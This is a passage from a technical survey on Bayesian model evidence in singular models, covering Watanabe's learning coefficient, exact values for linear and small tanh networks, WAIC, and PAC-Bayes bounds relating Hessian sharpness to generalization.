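
Sampling noise complicates the comparison, because the sample mean is never exactly zero. If it is one standard deviation below zero, the training loss at w = 0 has a curvature of 0.028, and the Laplace formula gives a penalty of 2.8 nats, close to the true value of 3.0. If the sample mean is only a hundredth of a standard deviation below zero, the formula gives 0.7 nats, while the true penalty is 2.6. In this example the Laplace approximation is often tolerable on real data, but its accuracy depends on where the sample mean happens to fall.

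### An exact test in linear models

For most singular models, nobody can compute the evidence exactly, but Rao measures the error in BIC by comparing it with the exact evidence in a linear regression model. Each output is xᵀBθ plus noise. The parameter vector θ has d = 6 components, but the fixed matrix B has rank r, so the data depend on only r combinations of them.

The exact free energy contains the term ½ log det(I + (τ²/σ²)AᵀA), where the rows of A are the vectors xᵀB, τ² is the prior variance and σ² is the noise variance. r eigenvalues of AᵀA grow in proportion to n and add ½ log n each, while the others are zero and add nothing. So λ = r/2, and BIC's estimate of the log evidence should fall below the true value by (d/2 − λ) log n. Rao simulated data sets of increasing size and fitted a line to the error as a function of log n.

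| Rank r | Predicted slope of BIC's error | Measured slope | Measured slope with λ in place of d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Rao's formal statement of the result has the opposite sign, but the expansions in its proof and the measurements both indicate that BIC's penalty is too large. These slopes come from one representative configuration. In another comparison, a regular model had a slope of 0.20 where the theory predicts zero, so the second decimal place means little.

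Rao also compared two descriptions of the same three-dimensional subspace, one using three vectors and the other using six. The exact log evidences were almost equal, at −297.53 and −297.76. BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, which favors the three-vector description far more than the exact values do. With λ in place of d/2, both came to −293.80. This removes the false preference but leaves an error of almost four nats, because the formula still omits the constant terms, which depend on the curvature.

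Rao's experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its framing suggests. Rao uses "Laplace approximation" to mean the penalty (d/2) log n, without the determinant or the prior. MacKay's version, which is exact for the regression models in the experiment, adds no penalty for directions without curvature. Rao's results are therefore evidence against penalizing every parameter, but not against using the Hessian. All of these models are minimally singular, so the rank of the Hessian gives the right exponent. A test that distinguishes λ from the exponent given by the rank needs a loss such as w⁴ or a²b².

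### Bounds on the evidence in singular models

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove bounds that cover losses with degenerate minima. They start from models in standard form, where the excess loss is a product of even powers of the coordinates, such as a²b⁴, and the coordinates lie between 0 and 1. Watanabe showed that a change of variables can bring a very general class of models into this form locally.

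The proof uses only elementary probability. Let T be the excess loss of a parameter drawn at random from the prior. Without sampling noise, the evidence relative to the best fit is the average of exp(−nT), so it depends on how often T is as small as 1/n, which is how often −log T exceeds log n. When the loss is in standard form, −log T is a sum of independent exponential variables, one for each coordinate that appears in the loss. Under a uniform prior, the variable for a coordinate with power 2k has rate 1/(2k). The variable with the lowest rate takes large values most often, so its rate, λ, determines how fast the evidence falls as n grows. If m variables share this rate, a large sum can arise in more ways, which adds a factor of (log n)^(m−1).

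The evidence therefore lies between two constant multiples of

(log n)^(m−1) / n^λ.

For a²b⁴ the rates are ½ and ¼, so the evidence falls as n^(−1/4). For a²b² they are both ½, which explains the factor log n found above. The theorem holds at finite n and not only in the limit, but it doesn't give the sizes of the two constants, so we can't use it to work out how many samples are needed before the exponent outweighs them. For data with sampling noise, a corresponding expansion has been derived in the case where all the rates are equal.

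They also study the mean-field approximation, an alternative to the Laplace approximation that replaces the posterior with a product of independent distributions, one for each coordinate. This always gives a lower bound on the log evidence. For models in standard form without sampling noise, they prove that the best such bound equals −λ log n up to a bounded error. The mean-field approximation therefore gets the exponent λ right where the Laplace approximation doesn't, even though the posterior is far from being such a product. However, it misses the term (m − 1) log log n. In numerical runs with two coordinates of equal rate, the fitted coefficient of log log n was below 0.003, while the coefficient in the exact expansion is 1.

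The mean-field result depends on finding coordinates that give the standard form, which is laborious even for the network with four weights. Bhattacharya and colleagues leave open whether the approximation works equally well in a model's original parameters.

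## The learning coefficient as the rate at which volume shrinks, 2001 to 2013

Each of the degenerate losses above required a separate calculation. Watanabe proved that a single volume law holds for all of them and for any other analytic loss. He also proved that the law's exponent determines how fast the Bayesian penalty grows with the amount of data.

### The volume law and the free energy

As the tolerance ε goes to zero, the basin volume follows

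V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where the learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, and c is a positive constant. With n samples, the free energy is

−log Z_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe proved this for the free energy averaged over training sets (journal version: *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, Watanabe, 2001). If the prior is positive at the minima, λ is at most d/2. BIC's penalty corresponds to λ = d/2 and m = 1, so with enough data it is either right or too large.

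A short integral shows why the same exponent appears in both formulas. Leave out sampling noise and sort the parameters by their excess loss t. The volume with excess loss between t and t + dt is V′(t) dt, and each parameter in it has weight exp(−nt). Suppose that V(t) = ct^λ. Then, with the substitution s = nt,

∫ exp(−nt) V′(t) dt = cλ n^(−λ) ∫ s^(λ−1) exp(−s) ds = c Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ).

Minus the logarithm of this is λ log n − log(cΓ(λ+1)). For the loss w⁴, c = 2 and Γ(5/4) ≈ 0.906, which gives the 1.813 n^(−1/4) found earlier. If V also contains the factor (−log t)^(m−1), then −log t = log n − log s, where log n dominates for large n. A factor (log n)^(m−1) comes out of the integral and becomes the term −(m − 1) log log n. The prefactor c, where curvature enters, ends up in the bounded remainder. (With a non-uniform prior, V measures prior probability instead of volume.)

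Sampling noise doesn't change the terms of the average free energy that grow with n. Let K(w) be the excess population loss and K_n(w) the excess training loss. Watanabe shows that they differ by at most A√(K/n), where A is a random number whose mean square has a bound that doesn't depend on n. This implies nK_n ≥ ½(nK − A²), so noise can lower the free energy by at most about λ log 2, the effect of halving the number of samples, plus A²/2. By Jensen's inequality, noise can't raise the average free energy. Both bounds grow as λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

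One of the theorem's three main conditions is that the parameter space is compact, meaning closed and bounded, so that the set of minima can't extend to infinity.

The log-likelihood must be analytic in the parameters, meaning that near each point it equals its Taylor series. Networks with tanh activations satisfy this, but the ReLU is not analytic because it has a kink at zero. Derivatives of every order aren't enough, as the loss exp(−1/w²) shows. The region where this loss is below ε has width 2/√log(1/ε), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ exists.

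The remaining condition, relatively finite variance, requires all the optimal parameters to give the same distribution. It also requires the log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and any other parameter to have a mean at least as large as some fixed positive constant times its mean square. The condition fails, for example, if the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 but the model allows only means with absolute value 1 or more. The means 1 and −1 are both optimal but give different distributions. With 10,000 samples, the difference between their total training losses has a standard deviation of 200, whereas log n is only 9.2.

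The 2001 theorem assumed that the model can represent the true distribution, in which case relatively finite variance holds automatically. Watanabe later extended the expansion to other cases, in the paper that introduced WBIC, an estimator of the free energy. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the relatively finite variance condition is for real data.

### Turning the loss into a product of powers

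The exponent is easy to read off when the loss is a product of even powers. For other losses, Watanabe relies on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, called resolution of singularities. In the form given by Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, it guarantees a change of variables w = g(u) that produces

K(g(u)) = u_1^(2k_1) u_2^(2k_2) … u_d^(2k_d)

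φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) u_2^(h_2) … u_d^(h_d)|

near every minimum. Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g stretches or shrinks volume, and b(u) is positive. Several overlapping coordinate systems, called charts, may be necessary to cover all the minima. The learning coefficient is then

λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

with the minimum over all coordinates and all charts. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that reach this minimum. The h_j in this rule are exponents in the Jacobian. They are not the curvatures h_i of the earlier sections.

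The case of one coordinate u between 0 and 1, with volume density u^h and loss u^(2k), shows where the rule comes from. The loss is below ε when u is below ε^(1/(2k)), and the volume of that region is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). When the loss and density are products of such powers over several coordinates, the smallest exponent sets how fast the volume shrinks, and ties for the smallest add logarithmic factors, as before.

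Lau and colleagues show that a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so it affects c but not λ or m. Hironaka's map, by contrast, can map a whole line or surface of u to a single point of w. The Jacobian is zero on that line or surface, and h_j measures how quickly it approaches zero.

The bowl w_1² + w_2² is a sum, but substituting w_1 = u_1 and w_2 = u_1u_2 turns it into the product u_1²(1 + u_2²). The factor 1 + u_2² is always positive, so it doesn't affect λ. The exponent of u_1 is 2k_1 = 2 in the loss and h_1 = 1 in the Jacobian |u_1|, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This chart covers the points where |w_2| is no larger than |w_1|, and swapping the coordinates covers the rest with the same result. The value λ = 1 agrees with the area of the disc where the loss is at most ε, which is πε and therefore proportional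 to the first power of ε.

For the loss (w_1² + w_2²)⁴, polar coordinates are enough to find the learning coefficient λ. The loss is ρ⁸, where ρ is the distance from the origin, and the area element is ρ dρ dθ. Hence λ = (1 + 1)/8 = ¼. Omitting the Jacobian factor ρ from the area element would incorrectly give ⅛.

The losses w_1²w_2⁴ and w_1²w_2² are already products of powers, so the rates found earlier for a²b⁴ and a²b² apply. They give λ = ¼ and m = 1 for the first loss, and λ = ½ and m = 2 for the second.

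Calculating the area where w_1²w_2² is below ε, on the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, confirms the second result. When |w_2| is less than √ε, the loss is below ε for every w_1 in the square. For larger |w_2|, the loss is below ε when |w_1| is less than √ε/|w_2|. Integrating over w_2 gives an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | m | V at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
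| w_1² + w_2² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| w_1²w_2² | 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | ½ | 2 | 0.22 |
| (w_1² + w_2²)⁴ | πε^(1/4) | ¼ | 1 | 0.31 |
| w_1²w_2⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | ¼ | 1 | 0.76 |

The last two losses have the same λ and m, although one has a single minimum and the other has minima that form a cross. Their volumes differ by a factor of 8/π, about 2.5, even in the limit. Neither λ nor the Hessian at the origin reflects this difference, since λ is the same for both losses and the Hessian is zero for both.

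Watanabe's original example is a network with four weights, which computes a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) when the correct output is zero. Near the origin, its loss behaves like (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)². Substituting a = x, b = y³w − yzw, c = zwx, d = y, where x, y, z and w are new coordinates (this x is not the network's input), turns the loss into x²y⁶w² times a positive factor, with Jacobian |xy³w|. The coordinates x and w each give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and y gives (3 + 1)/6 = ⅔. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest of these values, ⅔, compared with 2 for a regular model with four parameters.

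The prior can change λ if it is zero at the minima. Jeffreys' prior is zero wherever the Fisher information matrix is singular, and Watanabe notes in his review that λ ≥ d/2 in singular models with this prior. For the bell curve centred on w², the Fisher information is 8w², so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |w|. This raises h from 0 to 1 and λ from ¼ to ½, the regular value. The advantage of a degenerate minimum therefore depends on how much weight the prior gives to the region around it, as the advantage of a flat minimum did in Balasubramanian's analysis.

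There is also a definition that needs no change of variables. The zeta function of the model is

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

which converges when the real part of z is positive and extends to the rest of the complex plane except for isolated poles, where it becomes infinite. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m. If V(t) = t^λ for t between 0 and 1, for instance, the integral is λ/(z + λ), which is infinite at z = −λ. Algebraic geometers had already studied λ under the name real log canonical threshold.

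### One exponent for each minimum

A model can have different exponents at different minima. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that the exponent for the whole parameter space is the smallest of the local ones. In the earlier example with an isolated minimum and a line of minima, the isolated point has λ = ¼ and the line has λ = ½, so the whole model has λ = ¼.

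Lau and colleagues restrict the volume law to a small ball around one chosen minimum and call the exponent there the local learning coefficient. This coefficient appears in the ball's free energy only if no equally good minimum inside the ball has a smaller exponent.

The boundary of the parameter space can also affect the exponent. Lin considers the function xy² near the origin in the positive quadrant, where its exponent is ⅔ on the region x ≤ y and ½ on the region y ≤ x. This makes models harder to compare in practice, because the parameters of a simple model often lie on the boundary of a more complex model's parameter space.

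### An effective dimension that can be a fraction

A singular model with learning coefficient λ has the same log n term in its free energy as a regular model with 2λ parameters. In this sense, 2λ is an effective dimension. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains this effective dimension in terms of how volume scales.

Suppose the tolerance falls to a quarter of its value. The low-loss region becomes half as wide along each curved direction, so with D such directions its volume falls by a factor of 2^D. In general, when m = 1, the volume falls by a factor of 2^(2λ). A direction along which the loss stays constant adds nothing to 2λ. Along a quartic direction, the width falls only by a factor of √2, so the direction counts as half a dimension.

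In the tanh network, 2λ is 4/3, which is the sum of two parts at the point a = 1, c = 2, b = d = 0. If b and d change so that ab + cd moves away from zero, the loss grows quadratically, which contributes 1 to 2λ. If they change so that ab + cd stays at zero, the loss grows only as the sixth power of the change, which contributes ⅓. Counting directions can't give the value of 2λ here, just as it can't in the similar network of Bhattacharya and colleagues.

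### Exact values for linear networks

Finding Hironaka's map for a real model is usually impractical, so most exact values come from arguments specific to one architecture. The simplest case with layers is reduced-rank regression, a linear network that multiplies its input by a matrix B and then by a matrix A. If the network has N inputs, N hidden units and N outputs, and the correct output is always zero, then λ is 3N²/8 for even N and (3N² + 1)/8 for odd N. Aoyagi and Watanabe obtained this result, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) uses it for comparison.

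With N = 100, λ is 3,750, whereas BIC would use 10,000, half the network's 20,000 weights. A single matrix computes exactly the same functions with 10,000 weights, but because that model is regular, its λ is 5,000. The two-matrix network therefore has a lower penalty, even though it has twice as many parameters.

For even N, counting curved directions explains the value. At minima where A and B each have rank N/2 and AB = 0, the loss is curved in 3N²/4 directions, and half of that is 3N²/8. These minima are minimally singular, so half the Hessian rank there gives the right exponent. At A = B = 0 the Hessian rank is zero, which would suggest λ = 0, but the true exponent is also 3N²/8 because every ball around the origin contains these rank-N/2 minima.

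Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the formula for linear networks of any depth. Let the layers, including input and output, have widths N_0, …, N_D, and let the true map have rank q. Write E_s = N_s − q for the spare width of each layer. Choose the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers such that the sum S of their spare widths is at least ℓE_s for every chosen layer and less than ℓE_s for every other. Then

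λ = ½q(N_0 + N_D − q) + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ΣE_s² + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

where ΣE_s² runs over the chosen layers and a is the remainder when ℓ divides S, with ℓ in place of zero. The multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. The leading term is half the dimension of the set of matrices of rank q, and the others are the cost of the spare width. If q equals the width of some layer, only the leading term remains. Biases add ½ for each output.

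For layers of 100 units, the formula gives the following values:

| Weight matrices | Parameters | d/2 | λ, true output zero | λ, true map of full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 3,125 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 | 5,000 |

So λ depends on the task as well as the architecture. Extra depth lowers it only when the network has capacity that the task doesn't use. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that Aoyagi's result assumes the true function is linear and has a rank small enough for the network to represent it.

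Aoyagi also extends the method to three-layer ReLU networks and to softmax outputs. For ReLU networks, Aoyagi divides the input space into regions by which units are active, because the network is linear within each region, and removes units that are never active.

### Bounds for networks with one hidden layer

For nonlinear networks with several inputs, exact values are rare, but Kurumadani derives an upper bound on 2λ that is the sum of two counts. The first is the number of weights of the hidden units that the task needs. The second comes from the redundant units and counts terms in the Taylor series of the activation function. At each order p in the series, the number of available terms is the number of monomials of degree p in the inputs, multiplied by the number of outputs. One counts terms from the lowest order up, with fractions allowed, until the sum of their orders reaches the number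 of incoming weights of the redundant units or the count reaches the number of their outgoing weights.

For Watanabe's network with two tanh units, the capacity is 2. The Taylor series of tanh has only odd terms, so there is one item at each of the weights 1, 3, 5 and so on. The item of weight 1 and a third of the item of weight 3 fill the capacity, which gives 2λ = 4/3, as before. The activation function e^x − 1 has terms of every order, so the second item has weight 2 and half of it fits. This gives 2λ = 3/2, which matches the λ = ¾ that Bhattacharya and colleagues found.

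The bound agrees with the known exact values when there is a single input, but it can be too high in reduced-rank regression. For equal widths and a true output of zero, it gives N²/2, whereas the exact value is about 3N²/8.

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, asks whether singularities still matter in wide networks. For a network with one input, one output and H tanh units learning the zero function, the exact learning coefficient is close to √H/2. With 100 units it is 5, although the network has 200 weights.

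The larger example has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, again with zero as the correct output. If the incoming weights stay fixed at random values, the model is regular, and λ is half the number of outgoing weights, or 500,000. If training adjusts all two million weights, Watanabe puts λ at no more than about 13,737. (The paper expresses both as generalization errors, which are λ/n to leading order.)

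The figure of 13,737 comes from a formula for the limit of a very wide hidden layer, and 10,000 units are too few for it. The derivation uses high-order Taylor terms, and 100 inputs already have 171,700 cubic monomials, far more than there are units. Kurumadani's rule applies at finite width. The total of 1,000,000 covers 10,000 items that count as 1 each and 330,000 that count as 3 each, so the bound on λ is 170,000. This is still only about a third of 500,000, and it supports Watanabe's main conclusion that training the incoming weights as well lowers λ. Watanabe also proves that, for any model and any sample size, the free energy with all weights adjustable is never higher than the average free energy with the incoming weights fixed at random.

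### Two-parameter models and singular functions

When Lin's paper appeared, no program could compute real log canonical thresholds. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters. The algorithm plots each term w_1^α w_2^β of the loss as the point (α, β), adds everything above and to the right of these points, and takes the convex hull. The diagonal enters this region at a point (δ, δ), and in suitable coordinates λ = 1/δ. For both w_1²w_2⁴ and (w_1² + w_2²)⁴, the point is (4, 4), so λ = ¼.

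The answer can be wrong in unsuitable coordinates. The loss (w_1 + w_2)⁴ is quartic in one direction and constant in the other, so λ = ¼, but in these coordinates δ = 2, which suggests ½. The algorithm corrects this by repeatedly substituting w_2 + bw_1^p for w_2. Earlier versions could run forever, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a limit on the number of substitutions needed. Their result requires the loss to be equivalent to a polynomial, meaning that the two have the same exponent.

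They applied it to small networks that reuse one 2×2 weight matrix in every layer and square the output of each hidden unit. The entries of the matrix depend on two parameters, and the true output is zero. For one to five layers, λ at the origin is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. These values are 3/4 divided by 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, the degrees of the network's output in the entries of the matrix. Each added layer raises the degree, and because the entries are small near the origin, this makes the loss there flatter.

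The set of functions that a polynomial network can compute may cross itself or have a cusp, even at functions that use every hidden unit. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows that these singularities often leave λ at its ordinary value. Let g be the number of independent continuous symmetries, such as rescaling. Small changes to the weights can then alter the function in at most d − g independent ways. If all d − g ways are available at every real parameter that computes the function, then λ = (d − g)/2 and m = 1. Only the symmetries lower λ below d/2 in this case, so λ has the same value as for a typical function that the network can compute.

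This is because λ depends only on the loss near individual parameters. Near each one, suitable coordinates turn the map from parameters to functions into a simple projection, so the minima are minimally singular. Where the set of functions crosses itself, the parameters that compute the same function lie in separate regions, and the volume of each region shrinks at the usual rate. In one of Graziani's examples, three families of parameters compute the same singular function, d − g is 8, and λ is half that, 4.

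At a cusp, some parameter that computes the function allows fewer than d − g independent changes, and λ is lower if that parameter lies inside the parameter space. A function can also have a lower λ without being a singular point of the set. For example, a network with input x and weights a and b that computes ba^s x^s, where s is at least 2, can represent every multiple of x^s. These functions form a straight line, which has no singular points, but λ is ½ when the true function is a nonzero multiple of x^s and 1/(2s) when it is zero.

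## What each account says about generalization error

The free energy depends only on data the model has already received, but Watanabe's theory uses it to predict generalization. The expected loss on the next sample is the expected free energy for n + 1 samples minus that for n samples, so it depends on the learning coefficient λ. The usual argument for flat minima uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a network's average error when random noise is added to its weights.

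### The loss on the next sample

A Bayesian predicts by averaging the model's probabilities over the posterior. With n samples, this gives the Bayes predictive distribution,

p*(y|x) = (1/Z_n) ∫ p(y|x,w) exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

For a new sample (x′, y′), the probability p(y′|x′,w) multiplies the likelihood of the first n samples. The integral is then the evidence for all n + 1 samples, so p*(y′|x′) = Z_(n+1)/Z_n. Writing F_n for the free energy −log Z_n, we get

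−log p*(y′|x′) = F_(n+1) − F_n.

The left side is the loss on a sample that did not influence the posterior, so its average over all possible data is the expected test loss. On the right side, the average free energy is nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded remainder. Increasing n by one adds L(w*) + λ log((n + 1)/n), which is approximately L(w*) + λ/n. The log log term changes by about (m − 1)/(n log n), which is smaller. The expected excess loss is therefore approximately λ/n.

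This derivation has a gap, because a bounded remainder could still change by more than 1/n from one sample to the next. Watanabe closes the gap by analysing the posterior directly. Murfet and colleagues cite Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, for the result. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) restates it under the conditions of the free energy theorem. One can check the result by hand for the bell curve centred on w with a wide uniform prior, where the excess is ½ log((n + 1)/n) and λ is ½.

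Curvature affects the prefactor c, which cancels in the subtraction. In a regular model, the excess loss is d/(2n) in the limit, regardless of the Hessian determinant.

Curvature still affects how soon the limit applies. In MacKay's linear model, direction i adds a penalty of ½ log(1 + nh_i/α), where α is the curvature that the prior adds. If the true weights are drawn from the prior, the expected excess loss is the increase in the total penalty from one more sample, which is about γ/(2n), where γ is MacKay's number of well-measured parameters. With curvatures 8 and 0.00001, α = 1 and 10,000 samples, the excess is 0.55/n. It gets close to the limiting value of 1/n only with far more than 100,000 samples.

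### Estimating the test loss without knowing λ

For most networks nobody knows λ, and nobody knows L(w*) for real data. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, estimates the expected test loss from the training data alone:

WAIC = −(1/n) Σ log p*(y_i|x_i) + V_n/n.

The first term is the training loss of the predictive distribution. V_n is the functional variance, which is the variance of log p(y_i|x_i,w) over the posterior, summed over the training samples.

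As n grows, half the average of V_n approaches a constant ν, called the singular fluctuation. Relative to the loss of the best parameter on the same data, the average training loss is (λ − 2ν)/n and the average test loss is λ/n. The difference is 2ν/n, which is also the average of V_n/n. WAIC adds V_n/n to the training loss, so on average it equals the expected test loss, up to terms smaller than 1/n. It estimates the sum L(w*) + λ/n and doesn't give λ separately.

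In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, λ and ν are both d/2. V_n then has mean d, so WAIC's penalty reduces to AIC's penalty of 1 per parameter.

Watanabe tested WAIC on a network with three inputs, three tanh units, three outputs and 18 weights, learning a function that needs only one hidden unit. Over 100 training sets of 200 samples, the excess test loss averaged 0.0264 nats, and the WAIC estimate was 0.0278. A regular model with 18 parameters would have an excess of 0.045. Watanabe estimated λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9. The estimate of λ comes from the same runs, so the agreement between λ/n and the measured excess loss is not an independent check of the formula. Kurumadani's counting rule gives an upper bound of 6 on λ for this network, which is consistent with the estimate of 5.6.

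In the same experiment, an older measure called the deviance information criterion gave an excess of −35.1. It evaluates the model at the posterior mean of its parameters. In a singular model, the average of two equivalent parameter settings is usually not equivalent to either of them.

WAIC tends to be unusually low on data sets where the test loss is unusually high. Watanabe also proves this for leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training sample from all the others. On any one data set, the excess cross-validation loss and the excess test loss add up to about 2λ/n, so one is unusually high when the other is unusually low. In the experiment, the correlation between WAIC and the true excess loss was −0.87. Choosing a model by WAIC lowers the loss on average, but a low WAIC on a particular data set can be due to chance.

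### Posterior averages and single networks

The value λ/n applies to predictions averaged over the posterior. Training produces one network, and researchers dispute whether that network resembles a draw from the posterior. If it does, its expected excess loss is (λ + ν)/n, according to formulas that Lau and colleagues take from Watanabe. With the estimates from the tanh experiment, this is 0.068 nats, whereas λ/n is 0.028 nats.

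The generalization error of maximum likelihood can be an even larger multiple of λ/n. The table compares the earlier bell curves, centred on w and w², with a third centred on w³.

| Centre | λ | Excess loss, Bayes predictive distribution | Excess loss, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | ½ | 1/(2n) | 1/(2n) |
| w² | ¼ | 1/(4n) | 1/(4n) |
| w³ | ⅙ | 1/(6n) | 1/(2n) |

Maximum likelihood moves the centre as close as possible to the sample mean. The excess loss is the square of the centre, which averages 1/(2n) in the first model. The second model can't produce a negative centre, so its estimate is zero half the time, which halves the average excess loss. The third model can produce any centre, so maximum likelihood gives the same predictions as in the first model and gains nothing from the smaller λ. Bayesian prediction does benefit, because a uniform prior over w gives more probability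 to centres near zero, where the true centre happens to be.

The generalization error of maximum likelihood is, in general, C/n. Murfet and colleagues explain that C comes from the maximum of a random process and is generally greater than λ in singular models. Watanabe adds that the maximum-likelihood estimate may diverge, and that its error may be very large even if it doesn't. Murfet and colleagues also found that averaging over the posterior of just a network's last layers generalized better than a single best estimate. Averaging over a Laplace approximation of the posterior performed poorly.

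The formula also has a local version. Lau and colleagues give the expected test loss of the posterior around one minimum w* as L(w*) + λ(w*)/n, where L is the population loss, λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient and n is the number of samples. They warn that the local learning coefficient doesn't determine test error by itself. With 60,000 samples, a difference of 60 in λ has the same effect on expected test loss as a difference of only 0.001 in L.

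### How the Hessian trace enters a PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a distribution Q over weights, which one may choose after seeing the data. It compares Q with a prior P fixed beforehand. Q is often called a posterior, but, as *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out, it can be any distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, for every Q at once:

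E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L_n] + 4 √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2n/δ)) / n ).

E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, which is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. It is large when Q is narrow and far from where most of P's probability lies.

This form comes from *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017). Q is a Gaussian of width σ in every direction around the trained weights ŵ, and P is a Gaussian of the same width around zero, so the relative entropy is ‖ŵ‖²/(2σ²). The training term is the loss at ŵ plus the average increase caused by the noise, which the paper calls expected sharpness.

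The Hessian appears when one expands this increase. At a minimum, noise u raises the loss by about ½uᵀHu. The average of u_iu_j is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute:

E_Q[L_n] ≈ L_n(ŵ) + ½σ² tr H.

For the same weight norm and σ, a flatter minimum (one with a smaller Hessian trace) gives a smaller upper bound on generalization error. Reducing σ lowers the sharpness term but raises the norm term. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that sharpness alone can't guarantee generalization.

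Their experiments support this. Among smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels, although they had learned nothing that generalizes. At equal expected sharpness, the networks trained on random labels had larger norms, so sharpness and norm together ranked the networks correctly. But together they did not explain why networks with more than 128 hidden units kept improving on handwritten digits. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites a study of over 10,000 trained models in which two such combinations had rank correlations with generalization of only 0.360 and 0.398.

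Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained informative bounds. They trained networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Then they adjusted the centre of Q and a separate width for each weight to minimize the bound. Since the classification error has no useful derivatives, they replaced it with a smooth loss that is never lower.

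| Network | Parameters | KL(Q‖P) in nats | Bound on error | Test error of the randomized network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Two layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| One layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | above 100% | 50.3% |

The network with 471,000 parameters needs only about 0.01 nats per parameter, so most of its weights tolerate a lot of noise. The bounds are several times the actual error, and they apply to a network that draws new weights for each prediction. Dziugaite and Roy note that setting a width for each weight separately gives a poor fit when the weights depend on one another. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes had the same problem.

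### From the trace to the free energy

The bound also has a linear form, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives for losses between 0 and some C. For any t > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L_n] + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/t + tC²/(8n).

To find the best Q, let Q* be the distribution proportional to P exp(−tL_n), known as the Gibbs posterior. Substituting it into the definition of relative entropy gives

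E_Q[L_n] + KL(Q‖P)/t = KL(Q‖Q*)/t − (1/t) log ∫ exp(−tL_n(w)) dP(w).

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q*. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and t = n, then Q* is the Bayesian posterior and the minimum is F_n/n, the free energy per sample. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) shows that, in this case, minimizing the bound is the same as maximizing the evidence. By Watanabe's expansion, the minimum exceeds L_n(w*) by about λ log n / n.

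The same trade-off can give either the trace or the learning coefficient, depending on the choice of Q. Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl and P is a Gaussian with variance 1/α. If Q may have a different variance along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the best variance along the i-th is 1/(nh_i + α), where h_i is the curvature in that direction. The trade-off's value at this Q, multiplied by n, is the penalty in MacKay's linear model. With enough data, this penalty depends on the curvatures through their product, the determinant, so a bowl with curvatures 8 and 2 has nearly the same penalty as one with curvatures 16 and 1. Their traces, 10 and 17, matter only when Q must have the same variance in every direction.

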